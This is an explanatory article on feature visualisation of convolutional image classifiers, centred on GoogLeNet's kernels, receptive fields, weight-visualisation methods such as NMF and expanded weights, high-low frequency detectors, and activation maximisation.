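# Feature visualisation of convolutional networks by optimising inputs, and its use on GoogLeNet's kernels

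## GoogLeNet, its kernels and two ways of picturing them

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that classify images. It produces a picture that strongly activates one chosen part of the network, so that a person can judge from the picture what that part responds to. The network takes the numbers that describe an image, passes them through layers of multiplications and additions, and outputs a score for each category. Training sets the constants in these layers, called weights, by adjusting them bit by bit until the scores are right for most of a large set of labelled photographs. Training does not label the numbers computed between the input and the scores, and feature visualisation is one attempt to work out afterwards what they represent.

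Most of the detailed work concerns a single network, GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition and described that year in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They called the design "Inception", and later writers often call the network InceptionV1.

### What a convolution does

The basic operation in GoogLeNet is the convolution, which a small example can illustrate. The left grid below shows a three-by-three-pixel patch of a greyscale image, with brightness from 0 (black) to 10 (white). The right grid is a kernel, a set of weights arranged in a grid of the same size.

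```
  patch          kernel

1   1   8      -1   0   1
1   1   8      -1   0   1
1   1   8      -1   0   1
```

Applying the kernel means multiplying each brightness by the weight in the same position and adding the nine products. The left column gives −3, the middle column 0 and the right column 24, so the total is 21. On an evenly bright patch of 8s, the total is 0 because the two outer columns cancel. On the mirror image of the first patch, bright on the left and dark on the right, the total is −21. The kernel therefore gives a high number at one kind of vertical edge, where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

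A convolution slides the kernel across the whole image, uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at each position, and writes the results into a new grid, called a channel. In GoogLeNet, each kernel also adds its own constant, and the result goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The 21 stays 21 and the −21 becomes 0, so after the ReLU the reversed edge and the blank patch both give 0. The number a unit gives for a particular image is its activation.

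In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the kernel needs three grids of weights, and the sum runs over all of them. Each grid is called a kernel slice, and the slices together make up the kernel. Deeper in the network, the inputs are the previous layer's channels, so a kernel can have dozens or hundreds of slices, each connecting one earlier channel to one later channel. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that a positive weight means activity in the earlier channel at that position raises activity in the later one, and a negative weight means it lowers it.

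The terms are used loosely, which confuses people. Each kernel produces exactly one channel, so writers use the name of either for both. *Visualizing Activations in GoogLeNet*, a blog post from the software company MathWorks, uses "channel 33" for a unit's output and "the 33rd filter" for the same unit's weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the "channel (or detector)". Articles in Distill, the online journal that published much of this work, often use "neuron" for a whole channel. The distinction matters in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which also uses "neuron" in a narrower sense, for a channel at one position only.

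### The network

GoogLeNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 64 kernels of 7 by 7 by 3 weights, or 9,408 weights in total. The kernels move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so each output channel is 112 by 112. *Going deeper with convolutions* lists 2.7K parameters for this layer, which does not match that total, but the weight array that MathWorks prints does have the shape 7 × 7 × 3 × 64. A max-pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small window, which halves the grid's width and height again. A layer of 1×1 kernels, a layer of 3×3 kernels and another pooling step follow.

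A 1×1 kernel sounds pointless. It has no width, so it cannot register an edge or any other arrangement in space. What it can do is mix: at each position it takes a weighted sum across all the channels there. GoogLeNet relies on this heavily in the nine inception modules that make up the rest of its body. Each module sends its input down four parallel branches:

- a 1×1 convolution;
- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 one;
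- a 1×1 convolution followed by a 5×5 one;
- a 3×3 max-pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution.

The module then stacks the output channels of its four branches. In the first module, mixed3a, the branches yield 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, or 256 in all.

The 1×1 convolutions in front of the larger kernels are bottlenecks that save computation. The input to mixed3a has 192 channels, and a 5×5 kernel reading all of them would need 4,800 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the 192 channels to 16, so a 5×5 kernel needs only 400. This makes the connection between two channels in neighbouring modules harder to inspect, because on these branches there is no single grid of weights for it. Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps together to get one, and they acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU in between.

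After the last module, mixed5b, the network has 1,024 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. It averages each channel over the grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A final linear layer turns those into 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet category, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers with weights. They trained on about 1.2 million images, and a combination of seven such networks won the 2014 classification contest. The right answer was missing from the combination's top five predictions for 6.67% of test images. For a single network run once per image, the equivalent figure was 10.07% on the validation set.

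The table below uses the labels from the Distill articles. People have made the most thorough attempts at naming channels in the first five layers, which contain 1,056 channels in total.

| Layer | Operation | Channels | Output grid | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 |
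| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | inception module | 256 | 28 × 28 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | inception module | 480 | 28 × 28 | up to 91 |

The last column needs explaining. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width along a single path through the network:

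r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the kernel width of layer l and the s's are the strides of the layers before it. The field of conv2d0 is 7 pixels wide. The pooling after it has width 3 and works on values two pixels apart, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 11. The 1×1 convolution adds nothing. The 3×3 convolution works on values four pixels apart and adds 8, which makes 19. The second pooling adds 8 more, which makes 27, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3a adds 32, which makes 59. The table says "up to" because the module's other branches have smaller fields, down to 27 pixels for the plain 1×1 branch. By mixed4b the longest path spans 235 pixels, which is wider than the image.

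These are outer limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have more routes to the unit than pixels at the rim, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the influence falls off in a bell shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical area. (The GoogLeNet paper itself uses "receptive field" for the 224 by 224 input, which is a different thing.)

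### Two pictures of one channel

One way to picture a channel is to draw its kernel. Each slice of the kernel is a small grid of numbers, which can be shown as shades of grey or as heights. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a Distill article, likens a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a program, because they ultimately produce its behaviour. The MathWorks post tries drawing a kernel from the first layer, that of channel 43. This channel gave high values on the author's green shirt and low ones on his skin. When he plotted the kernel's three slices, he found that it computes, very roughly, the local average of green minus the local average of red. He says he could not explain everything in the plot.

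The other way is to display an input image that gives the channel a high activation, instead of displaying the weights. There are two methods for obtaining such an image.

The simple way to picture what a channel responds to is to search for images that activate it. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech's deep learning course *CS 4803 / 7643* describe choosing a layer and a channel, running many images through the network, and recording the channel's values. The images with the highest values, or the patches that caused those values, are the channel's dataset examples. Their great advantage is that they are real photographs, and the search can also find images that activate the channel only moderately. Their weakness is that a photograph contains many things. If the top twenty all show a dog on a lawn, the channel may respond to fur, to the shape of a head or to grass, and the photographs alone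 are not enough to tell which.

The second way is to make the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, were looking for good qualitative interpretations of high-level features. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with posing the task as an optimisation problem under the name activation maximisation. With the allowed images written in, the problem is:

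x* = arg max a(x), over all x in S

Here x is an image, a(x) is the activation it produces in the chosen unit, S is the set of images the search may consider, and x* is the image in S with the highest activation. For GoogLeNet, x consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so trying every image is impossible, and the search uses the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels instead. The gradient contains, for each of those numbers, the rate at which the activation changes when that number alone increases slightly. The computer raises the numbers whose rate is positive and lowers those whose rate is negative, each in proportion to its rate. If the step is small, the new image has a slightly higher activation. The computer then recalculates the gradient and takes another step.

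With the toy kernel, the optimisation can start from a flat grey patch with every pixel at 5, where the sum (before the ReLU) is 0. Raising a pixel by 1 changes the sum by that pixel's weight, so the gradient is the kernel itself. One step of size 1 takes the left column to 4 and the right column to 6, giving a sum of 6. A second step takes them to 3 and 7, giving a sum of 12. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white, the middle is still grey and the sum is 30. The process stops there only because brightness must stay between 0 and 10. Without that limit the sum would grow forever and the problem would have no solution, so the formula must include S.

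The finished patch is also a drawing of the kernel, so for a single position in the first layer, the two ways of picturing a channel give nearly the same result. In deeper layers the results differ, because ReLUs and poolings lie between the pixels and the unit, and the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels. The computer calculates the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but uses it to change the image while the weights stay fixed. The optimisation ends at a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

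Limiting the brightness range is too weak a restriction in practice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that a search with no further constraint ends in noise and fine repeating patterns to which the network responds strongly, and much of the published work on the technique is about shrinking S, or penalising parts of it, to keep such images out. The objective a(x) can be the activation at one position, or the activation of the whole channel summed or averaged over positions, which the 2017 article uses for most of its images. The difference is easy to see in an early layer such as mixed3a, where a unit covers only a small region and so, as the appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes, the whole-channel image is a tiling of one small motif.

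Olah and colleagues argue that an optimised image, unlike a dataset example, establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation. This is slightly too strong, because the limits on S and the starting noise also shape the image, but the lawn behind the dog would have no reason to appear in it unless the channel responds to grass. Dataset examples show what activates the channel in ordinary use, including things that the optimised image happens to leave out. For channel 143 of mixed4a, the basic optimised image could pass for the top of a dog's head, with eyes, but one of the dataset examples was a spoon. Its colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the channel mostly responds to fur texture.

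GoogLeNet seems to be the standard subject more because of the work already done on it than because anyone claims it is typical. The 2017 article came with open-source code and pictures of every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b, and the Distill articles of 2020 built on the same network. Gorton (2024) returned to its first five layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Anyone with a new method can check it against channels that other people have already described. It is less certain whether the descriptions carry over to other networks. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they call their evidence on this question anecdotal. People first want the images to show what in a photograph raises a given channel's activation. Once they know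 this for many channels, they can ask what sort of thing a whole layer responds to and how, for example, channels for eyes, snouts and fur feed into one for dog heads. All of this depends on the description of each channel being right, which can be tested by checking whether it predicts the channel's activation on an image that wasn't used to write it.

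## First-layer kernels shown as images, and why deeper kernels cannot be

The first layer of GoogLeNet, conv2d0, is the only one whose kernels read colours. Each of its 64 kernels has the format of a colour image of 7 by 7 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue weight at each position. To print the kernel, a program uses the three weights at each position as the colour of one pixel. Weights can be negative and brightness cannot, so the program has to rescale them, for instance by this rule:

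brightness = 0.5 + w / (2m)

Here w is the weight and m is the largest absolute weight. A weight of 0 appears mid-grey, m appears at full brightness and −m appears black. If each kernel gets its own m, one with tiny weights looks as vivid as one with large weights. If all 64 share one m, a few kernels with large weights can leave the rest looking grey. This can happen in practice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) saw a few first-layer kernels dominate during training, so they capped the kernels' magnitude.

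### What the printed kernels show

Most of the images from conv2d0 show either a Gabor filter or a colour-contrast detector. A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell curve, so it looks like parallel light and dark stripes at some angle, strongest in the middle and fading towards the edge. A unit with such a kernel responds to edges and stripes at that angle. A colour-contrast detector has one colour on one side and roughly its complement on the other, such as blue and yellow.

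The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs of opposite sign, so one looks like a photographic negative of the other. This is probably because of the ReLU, which keeps the previous section's toy kernel from responding to an edge that goes from light to dark. The same kernel with every sign reversed responds to that edge but not to the opposite one, so the two channels together cover both.

In other vision networks both patterns are usually cleaner than in GoogLeNet, probably because the corrections that training sends back from the output did not reach GoogLeNet's early layers very well. GoogLeNet predates the general use of batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs in a steady range during training, and of Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight. This explanation is a guess that we cannot confirm from the finished weights.

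Images of kernels can help improve a network's design. When Zeiler and Fergus printed the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, they saw very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. They cut the kernel width from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) from 4 pixels to 2, the same values as in GoogLeNet. The top-5 error of a single network on the validation set fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

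Gabor filters in a classifier may owe more to the statistics of photographs than to the classification task, because they also appear without labels. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) shows AlexNet's first-layer kernels alongside Gabor filters obtained by applying independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits signals into independent parts without using labels, to 100,000 patches of ImageNet photographs.

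A different training objective can change the pattern, though. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) studies networks trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. It predicts that their first-layer weights will become sinusoids, plain waves without the fading of a Gabor filter. The printed 11×11 kernels matched this prediction on synthetic images and on three photographic datasets, including ImageNet.

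Colour patches are weaker evidence of learning. *The Shape of Events* (2026) classifies the 64 first-layer kernels of a ResNet-34, and one type is split smoothly between two near-complementary colours, much like those in GoogLeNet. But *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports patches of opposed colours in five small networks, one of them untrained. The other four were each trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with a different learning rule. A score measuring how strongly one stripe width dominates a kernel averaged 1.99 for ordinary backpropagation and 1.73 for the untrained network, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Colour patches in a small kernel may therefore be left over from the random starting weights.

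### Why a printed kernel is also a preferred input

Optimising an input for the toy kernel produced an image of the kernel itself, because a first-layer unit at one position is linear before the ReLU. If w is the list of its weights and x the list of pixel values it reads, its output is w·x, the sum of their products, plus a constant that doesn't affect which x is best. This sum equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. If x must have length 1, only the angle can vary, so the output is highest when x points the same way as w. The best input is therefore w divided by its length.

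A unit that reads three grey pixels with weights w = (−1, 2, −1) has a weight vector of length √(1 + 4 + 1) ≈ 2.45. The best input of length 1 is therefore (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), which gives a response of 2.45. These numbers make sense as an image only if they are departures from mid-grey, with the outer pixels slightly darker and the middle one brighter. Starting from grey doesn't change which departures are best, because the grey adds the same amount to the response whatever they are. The printing rule above also adds a multiple of w to mid-grey, so the print of a first-layer kernel is, up to contrast, the input that gives the largest response among all those equally far from grey.

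The same unit gives a different picture if each pixel must instead lie between 0 and 1. Each pixel adds its own product to the sum independently, so the best value is 1 where the weight is positive and 0 where it is negative. For this unit, the best image is (0, 1, 0), with a response of 2. Weights of (−5, 2, −0.1) would give the same image, so the picture now keeps only the signs of the weights. In a colour kernel, every pixel with no zero weights would become one of eight colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta), and the soft stripes of a Gabor filter would become hard ones.

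Because a kernel and its preferred input look alike in the first layer, people sometimes use one name for both in deeper layers, where they differ. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (Zheng, Helian and colleagues, 2026) describes visualising convolutional kernels in all four convolutional layers of a network that counts bacteria, but its pictures are optimised input images, not images of the kernels' weights.

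### From conv2d2 onwards

A kernel in conv2d2 has 3 × 3 × 64 weights, with one 3 × 3 slice for each channel of conv2d1. These channels don't correspond to red, green and blue, so the slices can't be combined into a colour image as they can in the first layer. A program could show each slice as a small grey square, but that would take 64 squares for one kernel and 12,288 for the layer's 192 kernels. The squares also wouldn't show what their input channels respond to, and without that information a bright corner means very little. *Visualizing Weights* lists this lack of context as an obstacle, along with connections that pass through an intermediate layer and the large number of weights, and offers several partial remedies.

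The quickest is to squeeze the many slices into three, so that the kernel fits into red, green and blue again. The method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Here the table W has a row for each position p and a column for each input channel c:

W(p, c) ≈ S(p, 1) × F(1, c) + S(p, 2) × F(2, c) + S(p, 3) × F(3, c)

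Each F is a fixed mixture of input channels, and each S is a small map of the kernel's weight on that mixture at each position. In the one-sided version that the Distill articles use, the numbers in F cannot be negative, but those in S can. Each factor therefore tends to group channels whose kernel weights are positive in the same places and negative in the same places. The program then displays the three S maps as the red, green and blue of one image.

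Such an image shows whether a kernel's weights form an orderly spatial pattern, but its colours have no fixed meaning. *Weight Banding* notes that the order of the factors is arbitrary and uses a heuristic to keep the colours consistent across kernels. Displayed this way, the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet shows horizontal stripes, as do those of other networks that pool before their final layers. A viewer could easily miss these stripes in thousands of separate grey squares.

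Another remedy is to keep the slices separate and label each with a feature visualisation of its input channel. For a chosen output channel, the diagram shows only the slices from the input channels with the largest weights to it. *Visualizing Weights* compares the feature visualisations to variable names in a program. Such a diagram might show that a curve detector has positive weights from a line detector along one arc and negative weights from it elsewhere. The labels can be wrong, as with the fur channel that had a spoon among its dataset examples, and a wrong label leads readers to misread the weights. The diagram also omits many small weights, and nobody knows how much they matter in total.

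One can also divide the kernel by position instead of by input channel. At each position, the kernel has one weight per input channel. These weights define a direction, a weighted combination of channels that can be visualised in the same way as a single channel. The result is a grid of images, one per position, that gives a compact overview of a large kernel. For a channel that responds to cars, the grid shows window-like patterns above wheel-like ones. The method fails where a position has large weights for several unrelated kinds of channel, because a single image of the combination cannot show them as alternatives.

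Expanded weights describe any connection through an intermediate layer, using the same multiplication that bypasses GoogLeNet's bottlenecks. If channel a feeds channel b with weight 2, and b feeds channel c with weight 3, that path contributes 6 to the expanded weight from a to c, which is the sum over all the channels in between. Kernels wider than one position need the same calculation for every combination of positions. In practice, a program replaces each ReLU with a linear step and takes the gradient of the later channel with respect to the earlier one. Skipping a bottleneck this way also means the reader doesn't have to interpret its few channels, which tend to mix unrelated things.

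Expanded weights can make a kernel easier to read. Channel 208 of mixed3b detects black and white in the centre of its field, and its five strongest inputs from mixed3a are channels that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that these inputs together make the channel respond to the absence of colour in the centre. Expansion over several layers usually gives smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals, and *Visualizing Weights* does not settle what they mean.

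### High-low frequency detectors

The most convincing use of these remedies is on fifteen channels in mixed3a. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), each responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and a smooth or blurred area on the other. Photographs that strongly activate one of them include a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, each sharp against a blurred background. Others show the text of a watermark, or brushed metal next to a shiny screen, so the channels also respond where there is no object boundary. When shown artificial patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, each channel responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees.

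Nobody had expected such a detector, but its kernel shows how it works. Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to channel 110 follow one of two layouts, positive on the left and negative on the right or the reverse. These layouts divide the input channels into two groups, and the other detectors have the same groups with the layouts rotated to other angles. NMF with two factors recovers the groups. Feature visualisation shows a generic fine texture for one factor and a generic smooth texture for the other, so the article calls them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Their spatial maps are nearly exact opposites, with positive weights in one where the other has negative weights.

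With 192 input channels and a 3×3 grid, each detector has 1,728 expanded weights, but two maps of nine numbers each, plus two mixtures shared by all the detectors, describe most of what it does. This description also held in a test on new images, each filled with a single artificial pattern. The HF-factor responded to fine patterns and the LF-factor to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

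GoogLeNet's design may partly explain why the factors are so clear. A bottleneck between conv2d2 and these channels already compresses the 192 channels into a few, much as NMF does. The article acknowledges this, but it finds similar pairs in AlexNet and two later networks without that bottleneck. A few inputs fit the pattern less well. Channel 181 of conv2d2 seems to have its own contrast between two sides, yet its weights to one detector look like those of an ordinary fine-texture channel.

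Mice may have something similar. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how cells in the visual cortex respond to photographs, optimised images for individual cells, and showed the images to the mice. Many cells responded most strongly to a texture in one part of the receptive field, however the texture was shifted, and a fixed pattern in the other part. For about three quarters of cells, the texture was finer than the pattern. The parallel with GoogLeNet is loose, but both arrangements would help to find object borders.

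### Where expanded weights mislead

In the next layer, mixed3b, high-low frequency detectors feed mainly into boundary detectors, which respond where one object ends and another begins. Channel 345 responds to vertical boundaries. It has strong positive weights from high-low detectors for vertical borders, whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. It also receives input from detectors for edges and colour contrasts.

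The expanded weights show almost no link from the texture channels in conv2d2 to this boundary detector, even though it responds to differences in texture. Let h be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. One high-low detector computes ReLU(h), its opposite computes ReLU(−h), and the boundary detector adds the two. The sum is 3 + 0 = 3 when h is 3 and 0 + 3 = 3 when h is −3, so the detector responds equally to both borders. Expanding the weights removes the ReLUs, and the sum becomes h + (−h), which is 0 for every image.

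*Visualizing Weights* shows this with channel 89 of conv2d2, which strongly affects the high-low detectors feeding channel 345 but seems to have no effect on channel 345 itself. A blank expanded kernel can therefore mean that two channels are unconnected, or that one raises the other in some images and lowers it in others. NMF has trouble here too. The boundary detector weights the detectors for both directions alike, so basic NMF puts them into one factor. The article suggests calculating the gradient for a particular image, or the largest gradient that any image can produce, but leaves both for later work.

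### Deep kernels that can be printed

Newer work has found ways of reading deep kernels without reducing their input channels to three. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025) splits 3×3 kernel slices into nine basic patterns, from coarse to fine. The three coarsest are an even average, a left-to-right gradient (the toy kernel of the previous section) and a top-to-bottom gradient. Trained with only these three patterns, ResNet50 reached 94% of its normal accuracy and VGG16 reached 92%. The paper also draws an analogy with relativity, but the result does not depend on it. The spatial pattern of a small deep slice can therefore be very simple, so most of the difficulty in reading a deep kernel lies in knowing what each slice's input channel represents.

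Some networks separate spatial filtering from channel mixing. In a depthwise convolution, each kernel reads only one channel, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. A standard 7×7 layer from 96 channels to 96 has 451,584 weights, while the depthwise version has 4,704 in its spatial kernels and 9,216 in its mixing step. Each spatial kernel is a single 7×7 grid, so it can be shown as a greyscale image at any depth in the network.

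*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) examines eight such kernels from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a recent network of this type. Earlier work had picked them out by clustering and search, and scaled and shifted copies of them can replace thousands of learned kernels with little loss of accuracy. Six resemble differences between neighbouring areas, one is a soft blob and one sharpens its input. Replacing the eight with idealised versions calculated from bell curves gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. But a deep-layer kernel that measures change from left to right does so in one particular channel, and an image of the kernel does not show what that channel responds to.

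### Deconvolution images

An early workaround was to trace single activations back to the pixels instead of displaying the kernels. Zeiler and Fergus showed a network a photograph, chose one activation in a deep layer and set the others in that layer to 0. They then ran the network's steps in reverse. Where max-pooling had kept the largest value in a window, they put that value back in its original position, which they had recorded during the forward pass. They set negative values to 0 and applied the same kernels, flipped horizontally and vertically. Repeating these steps down to the first layer gives an image of the parts of the photograph that contributed to the activation.

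They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolution images showed that the channel responded to grass in the background.

Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, used the method to look for sensitivity to blur in AlexNet. They first tested its second convolutional layer with 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, and only one channel that responded to a border between sharp and blurred areas met their strict criterion. The test was poorly suited to finding such channels because it blurred whole shapes. They then inspected deconvolution images for all 256 channels and judged by eye that 36 responded mainly to such borders. The AlexNet examples in the later paper *High-Low Frequency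 Detectors* come from the same layer.

A deconvolution image looks like a piece of the photograph used to produce it, because the recorded positions come from that photograph. The method therefore cannot show a pattern that none of the chosen photographs contains.

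## Optimising an image for one channel of GoogLeNet

Optimisation can start from random noise instead of a photograph, as in the first example in *Feature Visualization*, where Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image for channel 11 of mixed4a, the third inception module. A pooling step comes just before mixed4a, so with an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each of its channels is a 14 by 14 grid of 196 values. Each value can depend on a region up to 171 pixels wide, according to the receptive-field formula given earlier.

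To raise the average of these values, the computer takes a few thousand of the small gradient steps that the first section described. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update in its simplest form:

x ← x + η × ∂a(x)/∂x

Here a(x) is the average over the channel, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. On GoogLeNet, this update rule alone produces mostly noise. The rest of the 2017 recipe, which took researchers eight years to develop, is meant to prevent that noise.

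### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan and colleagues worked in 2009 with small networks of three hidden layers, trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on photographic patches of 12 by 12. They limited the search to images of a fixed length:

x* = arg max a(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is its average over the dataset. After every step, they rescaled the image to length ρ. Most of the nine random starting images they tried led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because a unit in the third layer could have had many separate maxima. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was optimised for.

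Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet, as far as they knew for the first time. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

x* = arg max [ℓₖ(x) − λ‖x‖²]

ℓₖ is the network's score for class k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The optimisation started from an image of zeros, and the average training image was added to the result at the end.

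For the toy kernel from the first section, the penalised objective is w·x − λ‖x‖², where x is the departure from mid-grey. Its gradient is w − 2λx, which is zero when x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.1 the best patch is five times the kernel, so the left column is 5 below grey and the right column 5 above it. This is the same black-and-white patch as before, but the search now stops there without any limit on brightness. The penalty does nothing to prevent noise, because it depends only on how far each pixel is from grey and would not change if the pixels were shuffled.

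The next step was to restrict how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, optimised noise for classes such as "banana" and reported that this worked poorly unless they also required the image to share some statistics with photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, a technique that became known as DeepDream. In the same month, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers that together gave clearer images.

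### Choosing what to maximise

The table lists five common objectives. A[i, j, z] is the activation of channel z at row i and column j of a layer, and ℓₖ is again the logit for class k, its score before the softmax.

| Objective | Quantity to raise | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| One position | A[i, j, z] | One instance of the channel's pattern |
| Whole channel | Mean of A[i, j, z] over i and j | The pattern repeated across the image |
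| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Sum of A[i, j, z]² over i, j and z | Whatever the layer already responds to in the starting image |
| Class logit | ℓₖ | Evidence for class k |
| Class probability | exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ) | Evidence for class k, or against the other classes |

The whole-channel objective covers many overlapping receptive fields. In mixed4a, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart and each has a field up to 171 pixels wide, so a pixel near the middle of the image can affect 100 or more of the channel's 196 values. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later Distill article, explains that copies of the pattern fill the whole image because every pixel is close to the centre of some position's field.

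With the one-position objective, some parts of the image hardly affect the unit, and the finished picture doesn't show which. The objective is still useful in deeper layers, where patterns are larger and more complex. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends it from mixed4c onwards. Mixed4c has channels for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leads.

The layer objective squares each activation A, and the derivative of A² is 2A, so if one channel has an activation of 3 and another has 1, the gradient pushes the first channel three times as hard. Activations that are already slightly stronger therefore gain more. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this effect in photographs of the sky, where a cloud that looks a little like a bird becomes more like one at every step until a detailed bird appears. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers add whole objects.

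To visualise a class, we can maximise either its logit or its probability, which is the network's actual output. Maximising the logit gives better images, because a class's probability can also be raised by lowering the logits of other classes. Suppose there are only three classes, one of them banana, and each has a logit of 2 and so a probability of one third. Raising the banana logit to 5 raises its probability to 91%. Lowering the other two logits to −1 has the same effect, even though the image contains no more evidence of a banana. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 other logits to lower. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for this reason, and when they tried probabilities the results were "not visually prominent".

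Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better images from logits, but they mention a second explanation: the softmax makes the search harder. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. It is about 0.001 at the start, when the 1,000 classes are about equally likely. They tried an equivalent formula that is usually easier to optimise, and it seemed no better than the raw probability. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, but they did not test the two explanations directly.

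Optimisation can also maximise the sum of several objectives. The tutorial for Lucid, the library that implements the 2017 article's methods, maximises channels 476 and 465 of mixed4a separately and then together. The separate runs reached 1,151 and 1,785, a sum of 2,936, while the joint run reached 2,312. A single image therefore activated both channels strongly, but less strongly in total than two separate images did.

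The tutorial uses each channel's value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a unit whose output is 0 usually has a gradient of 0 too, which gives no direction for changing the image. *Peeking inside Convnets*, a blog post on visualising single units, avoids this problem with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to 0. The change had little effect on the network's predictions.

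### Where the noise comes from

Fine patterns fill an unrestricted image. They are usually called high-frequency noise, where frequency means the number of times a wave repeats across the image. A Lucid notebook reproduces the problem with channel 452 of mixed4b and saves the image after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. Carefully tuning the learning rate does not remove the noise. A long run brings out some of what the channel responds to in photographs, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the noise still dominates.

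They attribute much of this to strided convolutions and pooling, which add their own patterns to the gradient. For example, if a kernel three pixels wide moves along a row of seven pixels two at a time, it reads pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7.

```
pixel                      1   2   3   4   5   6   7
times the kernel reads it  1   1   2   1   2   1   1
```

If all three weights are 1, the second row is also the gradient of the summed outputs. A step along this gradient adds fine stripes to the image, although the kernel has no stripes. In GoogLeNet's first layer, the kernel is seven pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so it covers the pixels along each row alternately three and four times. In two dimensions the counts are 9, 12 and 16, which makes a checkerboard. The real weights are not all equal, so the pattern is less regular, but the kernel still covers some pixels more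 often than their neighbours.

Max-pooling adds to the unevenness because it sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each window and 0 to the others. One strided convolution and three strided poolings lie between the pixels and mixed4a, and their patterns repeat every 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels.

The networks Erhan and colleagues used had no strides or pooling, and a fixed length was enough to give readable images. This fits the explanation, although those networks and images were also much smaller. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand the noise, but they think it is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer.

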